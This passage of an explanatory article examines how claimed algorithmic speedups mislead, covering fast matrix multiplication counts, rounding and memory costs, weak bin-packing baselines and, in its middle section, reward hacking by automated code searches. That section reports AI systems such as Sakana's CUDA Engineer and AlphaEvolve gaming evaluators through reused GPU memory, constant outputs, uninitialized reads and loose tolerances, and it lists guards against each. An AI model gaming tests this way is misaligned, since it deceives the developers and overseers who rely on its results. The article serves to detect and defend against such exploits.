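| First rational version, 2025 | 387/32 ≈ 12.09 | 6 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Revised, 315 other operations | 347/32 ≈ 10.84 | 6 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 204 other operations, 2026 | 7.375 | 6 | 1 million |
| The same, against the best form of two Strassen rounds | 7.375 | 5.73 | 24 million |
| Changed bases, 2026 | 5.67 | 5 | 4,500 |

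A square matrix with 3 × 10²⁰ rows has about 10⁴¹ entries, far more than any computer can store. One with a million rows has 10¹² entries and takes up eight terabytes at the usual eight bytes per entry, which a supercomputer can hold. The 2025 figure for the constant is outdated.

The last row of the table comes from a technique that converts both matrices into another representation at the start and converts the answer back at the end, so that each level of recursion needs fewer additions. The constant of 5.67 leaves out the conversions because their operation count grows more slowly than n^2.7925. For a single 4×4 product, the method needs 48 multiplications, 96 other operations inside the recursion and 141 for the conversions. The total is 285, which is 33 more than the plain version, and the method starts to use fewer operations than the plain version only at 64 rows. Including the slower-growing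 terms that Dumas and colleagues give for this method raises the crossover with Strassen's from 4,500 rows to roughly 25,000. They warn that a smaller constant does not imply a measured speedup.

All these sizes are calculated as if every operation took the same time, using memory took no time, and the recursion continued down to single numbers. In practice, programs switch to the school method for small blocks, where it needs fewer operations.

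That last simplification makes the new method look worse than it is. Suppose a program uses the 48-multiplication method once, at the top level, and the school method for the blocks. Compared with two rounds of Strassen's method, it saves one block multiplication and adds 48 block additions. With 25 rows per block, the saved multiplication would take 30,625 operations and the extra additions take 30,000, so the new method starts to use fewer operations at only about 100 rows. But the saving is small at every size, since removing one of 49 block multiplications cannot save more than about 2 percent.

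### Memory and rounding

Memory traffic can easily cancel a 2 percent saving. Theorists measure it separately from arithmetic, as the number of values that move between a small fast memory and a large slow one. A block addition reads two blocks and writes a third, so at eight bytes per number it moves 24 bytes for each entry. The 48 additional block additions therefore move 1,152 bytes per entry of a block.

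A processor might perform 50 billion operations and move 50 billion bytes a second. If the blocks do not stay in fast memory, moving the extra data takes at least as long as the saved multiplication would have, until each block has 576 rows. This raises the break-even size from about 100 rows to about 2,300. Machines with many cores usually perform more operations for each byte they can move, which raises the break-even size further. Widely used numerical libraries generally rely on the school method, partly because it reads memory in a regular pattern.

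The operation count also leaves out rounding errors. Fast methods compute some entries as the difference of large numbers, and rounding can wipe out a small result. Suppose a computer keeps eight significant digits, and a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10⁹. The top right entry of the product is 1, and the school method computes it exactly. Strassen's method computes it as a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. The difference 1 − 10⁹ rounds to −10⁹, so the two terms cancel and the method returns 0.

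Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, compared worst-case bounds on the largest error in the answer. The bounds depend on whether one measures the size of the input matrices by the largest entry or by the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Method | Error bound, by largest entry | Error bound, by sum of squares |
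|---|---|---|
| Strassen | n^3.585 | n^2.772 |
| Strassen, in Winograd's form | n^4.170 | n^3 |
| 48 multiplications, first rational version | n^4.085 | n^2.628 |
| 48 multiplications, accurate version | n^3.605 | n^2.335 |

By the first measure, the school method's bound grows only as n², and Strassen's original is the best of the fast methods. By the second, the accurate version is the best of the four. Dumas and colleagues also tested the methods on random matrices, and the accurate version had the smallest errors at almost every size. The methods ranked in the same order in these tests as they did by the second measure, so that measure is probably the better guide for ordinary data. The bounds describe worst cases, and typical errors are much smaller.

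The accurate version also needs more arithmetic. Its best known constant is 9.19, while the lowest constant among versions that need no conversions is 7.375. Strassen's original method, with 18 additions, has a constant of 7, so the accurate version needs fewer operations than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 90 million rows. No single version has both the accuracy of one and the speed of the other, so a report that attributes both to the same method is wrong.

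### Work that the count does not charge

Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes seven multiplications. *Multiplying 2 × 2 Sub-Blocks Using 4 Multiplications* (Moran and Schwartz, 2023) does not contradict this, because its count of four is an average over many block products inside a much larger matrix product.

Winograd's identity from 1968 computes a single 2×2 product with eight multiplications, four main ones and four for unwanted terms that are subtracted. In a large product, each block of A is multiplied by many blocks of B, but the unwanted terms that involve only A are the same every time and need computing only once. Suppose two 1,000×1,000 matrices are cut into 2×2 blocks. Each block of A takes part in 500 block products, so its two unwanted terms add only 2/500 of a multiplication to each. With the terms from B, the average is 4.008 multiplications per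 block product.

This saves four multiplications per block but adds four additions, so the total stays at about 12 operations. It helps only if a multiplication takes more time or energy than an addition. Moran and Schwartz put the ratio of the two times between 1.5 and 5 for 16-bit integers on one generation of Intel processors, and say the ratio is typically larger for energy. At a ratio of 5, a block takes the time of 28 additions instead of 44. The sharing also requires an outer method that uses the same combination of blocks in several products, which Strassen's method does not do. When somebody reports an average like this as the count for a single product, it appears to beat a theorem.

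Tables that a program stores in advance have the same effect, as with the 24 uncounted values behind Neri's 15-instruction sorting routine.

### Bits, approximations and parallel steps

Counting operations on whole machine words instead of single bits can make an old method look new. In arithmetic modulo 2 every entry is one bit, so the school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices A and B takes 112 bit operations. A processor can store each row of B in one word and, still using the school method, build each row of AB by adding the rows of B that it needs. This takes 16 word operations to select rows and 12 to add them, or 28 in all. For 64×64 matrices, the count falls from 520,192 bit operations to 8,128 word operations.

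AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method also looks different when one counts bit operations. Modulo 2, a multiplication is a logical AND and an addition is an exclusive OR, and processors perform both equally fast. The best known program for the method uses 170 additions, so a 4×4 product takes 217 operations, nearly twice as many as the school method. But it uses two fewer block multiplications than Strassen's method and only 14 more additions. If both recursions run down to single bits, it needs fewer operations than Strassen's by the time the matrices have 64 rows. The result that the press misread in 2022 therefore has a much smaller crossover size modulo 2 than AlphaEvolve's has for ordinary numbers.

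Approximate methods can also have lower counts than exact ones. In 1979 Dario Bini and colleagues found a way to multiply a 3×2 matrix by a 2×2 matrix approximately with 10 multiplications, while an exact method needs 11. Their method leads to an exponent of 2.78, lower than that of the 48-multiplication method. Theorists can remove the error with extra operations that do not affect the exponent, but a program that uses the formulas directly loses precision.

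Such formulas typically divide by a small number ε. The leftover error is about ε, and the division magnifies rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶/ε. The total error is smallest near ε = 10⁻⁸, which leaves only about eight correct digits out of 16, and repeated recursion loses more. Rosowski's paper also contains formulas with powers of ε, but their counts are not comparable with the exact formula's count of 46.

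Reports on parallel algorithms sometimes give the number of steps instead of the total work. With a billion processors, the school method can multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices in 11 steps, one for all the multiplications and ten to add up the results in pairs, but it still performs 2.15 billion operations. Laszlo Csanky showed in 1976 how to invert an n×n matrix in a number of parallel steps that grows only as the square of log n. His method does about n⁴ operations in total, compared with about n³ for the ordinary one. With 1,000 rows that is on the order of a thousand times as much work, so the method is an advance in parallel time but would be much slower on a single processor.

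### The 4×4 record at the end of 2026

The best known non-commutative method for multiplying 4×4 matrices still uses 48 multiplications in any number system where halving is possible, and 47 modulo 2. If the entries commute, the record is 46. The online catalogue *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists the accurate version and the version with a constant of 7.375 as the main developments of 2026. Both concern the number of additions or the size of the errors, not the number of multiplications.

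Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a 47-multiplication method over the complex numbers as an unsolved problem for AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, and the best proved lower bound is only 34. The problem statement is unusually clear that "additions and multiplications by fixed constants are free" in its operation count. It also requires exact coefficients, so an approximate method would not qualify.

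A 47-multiplication method would lower the recursion's exponent from 2.79 to 2.78. OpenAI's two proofs of October and November 2026 already showed that the true exponent is 9/4, so such a method would matter mainly for matrices of practical size. There it would save at most one block multiplication in 48, and it would be faster only if it did not need too many more additions.

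## Speedups produced by the test itself

Operation counts predict running time poorly, so many developers time the code instead and use the result as the score in an automated search. The search keeps whatever code scores well, even when the score comes from a fault in the evaluator rather than a real gain. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose one program in 10,000 triggers such a fault. A programmer who writes five versions of a routine will almost certainly never see it, but a search that tries 20,000 programs has an 86 percent chance of hitting it. The faulty program then tends to win, because real gains over well-written code are often below a factor of two, while a program that skips the work can appear a hundred times as fast. The largest speedups in a list of results are therefore the most likely to be false.

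### Sakana AI's GPU routines

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI published a paper on its AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into routines in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors (GPUs). It then used an evolutionary search to look for faster versions. Clark, in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of routines 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's.

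The evaluator came from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that range from single operations to whole neural networks. It ran each new routine on random inputs, compared the output with PyTorch's, and timed both routines on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The headline figures described only the best results. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported a median speedup of 1.34 over all 250 tasks.

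Outsiders soon tested the routines. A user of the social network X called main_horse timed one that Sakana had listed at 150 times PyTorch's speed, and found it three times slower than PyTorch. Some routines had passed the correctness check because the memory for their output already held the right answer. This can happen as follows:

1. The evaluator runs PyTorch's version, which leaves the right answer in a block of GPU memory.
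2. The evaluator keeps a copy for comparison and releases the block. PyTorch holds released blocks for reuse and does not erase them.
3. The new routine requests memory for its output and receives the same block.
4. The routine writes nothing and returns the block. The contents match the copy, so the routine passes, and it has taken almost no time.

Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, initially reported that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because they reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. By 24 February he had added a statement in which Sakana apologized and admitted that a memory exploit had let routines avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and that the system could exploit other faults in the tasks. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the real gains would be closer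 to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

In September the company released a rewritten paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), with a new benchmark, robust-kbench. The benchmark tests each routine with several input sizes and starting values and estimates its running time in more than one way. Lange, Sun and colleagues also ran an updated version of their system on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks they considered flawed. Their lists contain 88 such tasks.

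Two routines whose code was published had false speedups that did not depend on the memory fault. One appeared 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task has a softmax near the end, an operation that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so the softmax always gives 1, and the later steps turn that 1 into a constant. The routine writes the constant and skips the slow calculation before the softmax. The other routine, which multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, appeared 51 times as fast because the PyTorch baseline was inefficient.

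A few results like these can raise an average substantially. In a set of 200 tasks, one speedup of 124 raises the mean by about 0.6, and one of 51 raises it by 0.25. If both counted towards the 3.13, they account for about two fifths of the apparent gain.

The corrected figures are close to those in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published six days before Sakana's paper.

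| Measurement | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Sakana's announcement | 10 to 100 |
| Lange and colleagues, February, median of 250 tasks | 1.34 |
| METR, one model (o3-mini-high) | 1.81 |
| METR, best of several models on each task | 2.01 |
| Lange and colleagues, September, average of 200 tasks | 3.13 |
| The same without the flawed tasks | 1.49 |
| The same system on robust-kbench, best result | 2.5 |

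The rows use different tasks and different kinds of average, so they show only the rough size of the gains. Even the 2.5 figure applies to the input size the search optimized the routine for. On sizes outside the search, the routines for two simpler operations lost speed, while one for a larger block of a neural network kept its advantage.

### Four causes and their guards

*KernelBench v0.1*, a revised release of the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the faults its developers saw most often. These fall into four groups by cause.

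| Cause | Examples | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The new code does not compute the output | It returns memory that already holds the answer, passes the job to an existing library, or is never called | Fill the output memory with junk before each run, forbid library calls, and confirm with a profiler that the new code ran |
| The work falls outside the timed region | The clock stops before the GPU has finished | Wait for all GPU work to finish before starting and before stopping the clock |
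| There are too few test inputs | One input size, one kind of random number, or a task with a nearly constant answer | Vary sizes and distributions, and repair tasks whose answers barely change |
| The evaluator accepts random or stale results | The tolerance is too loose, or data survives from an earlier call | Scale the tolerance to the size of the answers, repeat runs and compare outputs, and pass all stored data in as input |

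A routine that passes its job to a library gives the right answer and is really fast, but its speed comes from the library, so it is not evidence that the AI wrote faster code. *Kevin* (2025) describes how a model trained on KernelBench tasks sometimes copied the reference implementation instead of writing a routine. Its developers added strict rules against this, and *Kevin* reports that training raised the model's mean speedup from 0.53 to 1.10.

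Test inputs drawn from the standard normal distribution nearly all fall between −5 and 5. A softmax routine that computes eˣ directly works for all of them, but in 32-bit arithmetic eˣ overflows once x passes about 88.7. The new KernelBench release can also draw inputs from distributions with more extreme values, such as the lognormal. About four in a million lognormal values are above 89, so an array of 16 million entries would contain around 60 of them and expose the error.

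Some of the old tasks had answers that didn't depend on the input. One pattern took the mean of a softmax over a list. The n outputs of a softmax add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and a routine could return that without reading the list. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired such tasks where it could and replaced the others. It still recommends reading the code of any routine with a high score, because new exploits kept appearing after each fix.

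### The least time the hardware allows

A reviewer can rule out some claimed speedups without reading the code, by checking them against memory bandwidth. A routine has to read its inputs from memory and write its output back, so it can't finish faster than the memory can move that data.

Adding two 4,096×4,096 arrays of 32-bit numbers requires reading both arrays and writing a third. Each array has about 16.8 million four-byte entries, or 67 MB, so the addition moves 201 MB. An H100's memory can move at most 3.35 TB a second, so the addition takes at least 60 microseconds. If the baseline takes 90 microseconds, no correct routine can be more than 1.5 times as fast, and a report of a tenfold speedup must be wrong.

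Arithmetic gives another floor. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works it out for the product of two 4,096×4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers:

- The school method takes about 137 billion operations. The H100 performs at most about 990 trillion a second on such numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- The three matrices take up about 100 MB, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds to move.

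The larger of the two is the minimum running time. A real routine should take noticeably longer, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip and no startup time.

The memory floor holds for every method that reads the whole input, provided the data starts and ends in main GPU memory. A legitimate routine could beat it on small arrays, which may already be in the chip's faster cache. The arithmetic floor holds only for the schoolbook method. One round of Strassen's method replaces eight block products with seven, which lowers the floor to about 0.121 milliseconds plus the time for the extra additions.

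Neither floor detects a modest false speedup. The 51-fold gain for diagonal matrices may also be physically possible, because any speedup is possible against a slow enough baseline.

### A 104-fold speedup that read garbage

*Case Study*, published by the company Wafer in January 2026, describes a fault that Wafer's automated checks missed but a physical limit exposed. An AI agent wrote a routine for an AMD MI300X GPU that multiplied 128 rows of input by a 16,384×16,384 matrix and then applied a softmax. The routine appeared to be 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch.

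The routine requested 65,792 bytes of fast on-chip memory, 256 more than the hardware allows. The version of AMD's software used in the test launched it anyway. The routine read uninitialized memory, returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds and passed the correctness check.

This happened because the evaluator accepted any number within 0.001 of the right one. Since 16,384 fractions that add up to 1 average only 0.00006, almost any small number was close enough. A routine that returned only zeros would also have passed, as long as no correct fraction exceeded 0.001.

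Wafer became suspicious because the routine's time was too short. The product takes about 69 billion additions and multiplications, and AMD lists the chip's peak speed as about 163 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic alone takes at least 0.42 milliseconds. The routine's time implied a speed about 20 times that peak (Wafer's estimate of roughly 1,000 times is too high). The baseline took about 2.1 milliseconds, so a correct routine using the school method could have been at most five times as fast.

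When engineers tested the routine again by hand, it still passed every check. The checks already ran each routine several times, but compared only the running times and discarded the outputs. Wafer now requires outputs for the same input to be bit-for-bit identical. The routine now fails because unfilled memory holds different values from run to run. A routine that gave the same wrong answer every time would still pass this check, and catching it requires a tighter tolerance.

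### Ordinary timing errors

Measurement errors can also produce a false speedup when the routine is correct and nothing has exploited the evaluator. They affect human-written code too, but a search makes them worse because it selects for them.

**Asynchronous execution.** A program hands a job to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. A timer stopped at that point measures only the handover, so a job that takes 5 milliseconds but only 10 microseconds to hand over appears 500 times as fast as it is. Waiting for the GPU fixes this only if the program waits for the right queue, because a GPU can process several queues of jobs. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab saw routines that ran in one queue while the evaluator timed another.

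**Warm-up.** The first run of a routine is often slow because the system has to load code, reserve memory and fill caches. Suppose two identical routines each take 1 millisecond, but the one tested first takes an extra 50 milliseconds on its first run. Over ten runs, the first routine averages 6 milliseconds and the second averages 1, so the second looks six times faster. Evaluators should discard the first few runs and alternate the order of the two routines.

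Starting a job on a GPU takes a few microseconds, however small the job is. Dozens of the old KernelBench tasks ran for only microseconds, so this launch overhead could hide the difference between a good routine and a naive one. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds. The revised version uses larger arrays and takes 6.97 milliseconds. The developers aimed for 1 to 15 milliseconds per task.

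A program's speed depends partly on where its code and data are in memory. Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues measured this in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009). They changed details that should not matter, such as the order in which the program's files were joined and the size of the user's environment variables, settings that the operating system copies into the program's memory. Depending on these details, the same compiler optimization made one program appear anywhere from roughly 8 percent slower to 10 percent faster. Charlie Curtsinger and Emery Berger, who later built a tool that randomizes memory layout, cite a worst case of 300 percent from that work.

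Repeating the test does not remove this bias, because every run of the same program file in the same environment tends to have a similar layout. Testers can correct for it by building and running both programs with many different layouts and comparing the averages. Without this step, a gain of one or two percent, such as the 1.7 percent that DeepMind announced for sorting long lists, could come from the layout alone.

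Timings vary by chance, so a search that keeps the fastest candidate tends to pick one whose timing was lucky. Sakana's first system generated 40 routines per task in its optimization stage. If 40 routines were equally fast and each timing had a random error of about 5 percent, the best would on average appear about 11 percent faster than it is. Timing the winner again and using only the new measurements removes this bias.

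### Scores that exploit rounding

Evaluators for mathematical constructions calculate a score from a formula instead of measuring running time, but a search can exploit their approximations too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes many examples from work with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, gives more in a post reproduced on neonvagabond.xyz.

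The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried asked for a function that maximizes a ratio of integrals. Earlier work had proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. Numerical estimates typically use a function's values at a limited number of points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an integral of 0 but an estimate of 1. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals a computer can calculate as sums, without sampling.

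Another problem tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a curve, already proved by Alexander Razborov, that gives the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for any given share of possible links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where a smaller area was better. AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible.

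The mistake was using straight lines. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a line between two points on it passes below the curve, through combinations that no network can achieve. Similarly, the square root curve has a height of ½ at x = ¼, but the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a height of only ¼ there. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible.

The curve never falls as links are added, and its slope never exceeds 3. The new evaluator therefore drew two lines from each point, a horizontal one to the left and one of slope 3 to the right. The curve lies on or below all of these lines, so no choice of points can score better than the true curve. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

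A third problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four others at exactly the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted nearly equal distances, so a polygon could get a near-perfect score by crowding its corners together. If four corners are within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any other corner differ by at most a billionth. Georgiev and colleagues divided the error by the square of the shortest side, which made crowded polygons score badly. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

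A small tolerance is sometimes harmless if someone removes it at the end. One popular test for these systems is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve allowed no overlap and reached a sum of 2.63586. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that other systems allow overlaps of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷.

A packing that breaks the rules by at most 10⁻⁶ becomes valid if every radius shrinks by 10⁻⁶. With 26 circles, this reduces the sum of the radii by 0.000026. Two records that differ by less than that cannot be ranked if one of them used the tolerance. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) ran its search with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and then found that shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸ was enough, which reduced the sum by 0.00000026. A separate run with AlphaEvolve's exact check reached 2.63598, so the improvement over AlphaEvolve, about 0.00012, is real.

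The 593 spheres that AlphaEvolve placed around a central one in 11 dimensions needed a similar last step. The search minimized the total overlap, which may never reach exactly zero in rounded arithmetic. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰, then relied on a mathematical argument that an exact arrangement exists nearby. They needed this argument because a small error alone doesn't prove that an exact solution exists, as the two-multiplication scheme with ε illustrates. For other constructions, a final check using whole numbers, fractions, or intervals certain to contain the true value serves the same purpose.

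Exact scores can still mislead about growth rates. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N numbers modulo a prime whose sums and products both take few distinct values. The best known constructions give about N^1.5 values for large N, and AlphaEvolve's sets did slightly better when the prime was about a billion and N about 30,000. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size and would disappear as N grew. In a related construction, the saving depends on log log N, which rises only from 2.3 to 5.4 between N = 30,000 and N = 10^100. No test at a practical size can show what happens in the limit, so a claimed growth rate needs a proof.

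### Legitimate routines flagged as cheating

Stricter checks also reject honest work. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes an entry to a METR challenge in which participants write a fast GPU routine and the AI model Claude reviews it for reward hacking. The task was to compute a running total that includes a number only if the count of positive numbers before it is odd. The participant added a standard setting meant to hide memory delays. The routine passed the correctness tests, and Claude's review found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system flagged the entry and barred it from the leaderboard. The flagged version processed about 423,000 elements a second, slightly fewer than the participant's baseline of about 430,000, so there was no suspicious speedup. This account comes from one participant and doesn't establish why the system flagged the entry.

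When few routines are faulty, a language model that checks them can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Lange and colleagues had language models judge whether routines were correct before running them. The models were right 73 to 82 percent of the time on small test sets in which half the routines were faulty. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on both faulty and good routines, and only 100 of 1,000 routines are faulty. It flags 80 of the faulty ones and 180 of the 900 good ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged routines are fine. A flag is therefore weak evidence of cheating, though it is useful for choosing which routines to test first, as Lange and colleagues used it.

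The bit-for-bit comparison that Wafer introduced can also reject correct routines, because the result of rounded addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 gives 1. Some GPU routines add numbers in whatever order their threads finish, so the last digits change between runs. For these routines, the evaluator should allow differences tiny relative to the answers.

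A new test can settle most accusations that a speedup came from the test itself. It should run the routine in a fresh process, fill the output memory with junk beforehand, use inputs of several sizes that the search never used, and time the run with a separate clock. If the answers are correct and the speedup remains, the routine is sound, regardless of what a judge said about it.

A routine can be correct without being a useful discovery. Lange and colleagues list as an exploit a routine that always returned the same constant. It gave the right answer for every input, and an equivalence checker that could simplify the softmax of a single number to 1 would have accepted it. The task was at fault, because its answer didn't depend on the calculation that the benchmark was supposed to time.

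## Weak baselines and results that were already known

A claim can be false even when the algorithm is correct and its timing is accurate. The developers may have compared the algorithm with a method not tuned for the task, or with a record that somebody had already beaten, or on inputs that happened to suit it. These mistakes are harder to spot than a faulty evaluator because every number in the report is correct.

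### FunSearch and bin packing

Bin packing is the problem of putting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version the items arrive one at a time, and the algorithm has to place each item before it sees the next. Most people use one of two simple rules. First fit puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it in the bin where it leaves the smallest gap.

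Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch had found better rules. The search started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the best packing possible when all the items are known in advance. In the OR lists, bins hold 150 units and item sizes from 20 to 100 are equally likely. In the Weibull lists, bins hold 100 units and most item sizes are near 40.

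| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 (longer) | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 (longer still) | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (longest) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch's code for the OR lists simplifies to a short rule. It puts an item in an existing bin if that would leave a gap of 7 units or less. Otherwise it uses a bin where the item would leave more than 21 units, and opens a new one if necessary. This works because no item is smaller than 20 units. Suppose a bin has 60 units left and an item of size 45 arrives. Best fit may put it there, which leaves 15 units that no item can fill. FunSearch's rule keeps the space for an item between 53 and 60.

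First fit and best fit use no information about future item sizes, while FunSearch was given training lists from the same distribution as the test lists, so it was compared with untuned baselines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention earlier evolved rules that beat best fit by using information about past items, but leave them out of their results table.

### Other lists and a tuned competitor

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five bin-packing rules from language-model searches, three of them FunSearch's, against five hand-designed rules on 6,064 lists of items from 12 collections. Best fit, a hand-designed rule, did best on average, using 5.85 percent more bins than the items' total size requires, and came first or tied for first in ten collections. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last in all 12 and used 113 percent more bins on average than the total size requires.

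FunSearch's OR rule came second overall, probably in part because its thresholds are fixed numbers no larger than 21. In one collection the bins hold 500,000 units or more, so almost every gap is larger than 21 and the rule behaves much like first fit.

Sim and colleagues also built 900 new lists with item sizes between 20 and 100, the same range as in the OR lists. Each list had a single winning rule. One of FunSearch's rules came within 1 percent of the winner on 28 percent of the lists it did not win, compared with 12 percent for best fit. The ranking had reversed because these lists resembled the ones FunSearch had trained on.

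A harder test is to beat FunSearch on its own lists. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) did this in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* using a rule with only two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, the rule picks the fullest such bin. Otherwise it picks a bin where the gap would be at least *b*, or opens a new one.

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, this rule used 2.71 percent fewer bins than best fit on OR-type lists, while FunSearch's rule used about 2.0 percent fewer. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 21 on Weibull lists, it used 3.39 percent fewer bins than best fit and 0.12 percent fewer than FunSearch's rule. Tuning and all the tests took a few minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues quote an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for a single FunSearch run.

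Herrmann and Pallez got the idea by studying what FunSearch's rules did, and they admit that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them. FunSearch found a real improvement for these lists over best fit, which was the baseline because it was the usual rule. But Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online rules that exploit size distributions like these, and they think the most likely reason is that nobody considered the question important.

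### Why the worst-case limit still stands

The theoretical limit for online bin packing concerns the worst possible list. Balogh, Békési and colleagues (2018) proved in *A new lower bound for classic online bin packing* that for every online algorithm there are arbitrarily long lists on which it uses at least 1.54278 times as many bins as the best packing.

A smaller example shows how such a proof works. Bins hold 100 units, and the list starts with 300 items of size 49. It may stop there, or 300 items of size 51 may follow. The best packing uses 150 bins for the short list and 300 for the long one.

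Suppose the algorithm packs 200 of the small items in pairs and the other 100 singly, using 200 bins, which is 4/3 of the minimum. If the large items then arrive, 100 of them join the single items and 200 need new bins. The total is 400 bins, again 4/3 of the minimum. Packing more pairs raises the ratio on the long list, and packing fewer raises it on the short one, so no online algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 4/3. Balogh and colleagues reach a bound of 1.54278 by using more batches, three ways for the list to continue, and item sizes that depend on how the algorithm packed the earlier items.

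FunSearch's excess of 0.03 percent over the lower bound on the number of bins for the longest Weibull lists doesn't contradict this theorem, because nobody chose those lists to make the algorithm perform badly. Best fit has a worst-case ratio of 1.7, but it was already within 4 percent of the lower bound on the same lists. The average ratio was therefore already far below 1.54, and lowering it further doesn't affect the worst-case limit.

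It is also easy to find a list on which FunSearch's OR rule does badly. If every item has size 45, three fit in a bin of capacity 150 and leave a gap of 15. The rule does not allow gaps between 8 and 21, so it puts only two items in each bin and uses 50 percent more bins than best fit. The two-threshold rule with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24 fails in the same way.

For online bin packing, algorithms designed for the worst case have come close to the theoretical limit. Martin (2026), in *Tightening the Online Bin Packing Gap from Both Sides*, lowered the best guaranteed ratio from 1.57829 to 1.57821 by retuning an existing algorithm and checking it with exact fractions. The ratio can fall by at most about another 0.035. A report that an algorithm has "beaten the limit" for bin packing would have to give a guaranteed ratio, not a percentage measured on test lists.

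### Simple methods that caught up

Similar disputes arose before language models became the main tool for program search. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and an independent set is a group of those points with no links between them. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and two colleagues at Amazon announced that a graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's links, matched or beat existing solvers. For the problem of finding the largest independent set, they compared it with a single older algorithm, which they ran on at most 500 points. That algorithm's running time grew as n^2.9, where n is the number of points.

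*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compares a neural network with one of the simplest methods for finding a large set of points with no links between them. The method repeatedly adds the point with the fewest remaining links to the set, then deletes that point and its neighbours from the graph. On random graphs where every point has five links, it found sets 6 percent larger than the neural network's. On graphs with a million points, it ran on a laptop more than 10,000 times as fast as the published times for the neural network.

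The Amazon researchers defended their work in Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*. They argued that greedy methods naturally do well on graphs with few links, and that they had also tested a different problem on denser graphs. They then changed the type of neural network and one setting. On graphs with three links per point, the new version matched the greedy method, reaching 94.7 percent of a proved upper bound on the size of the set. They conceded that a small gap might remain at five links per point.

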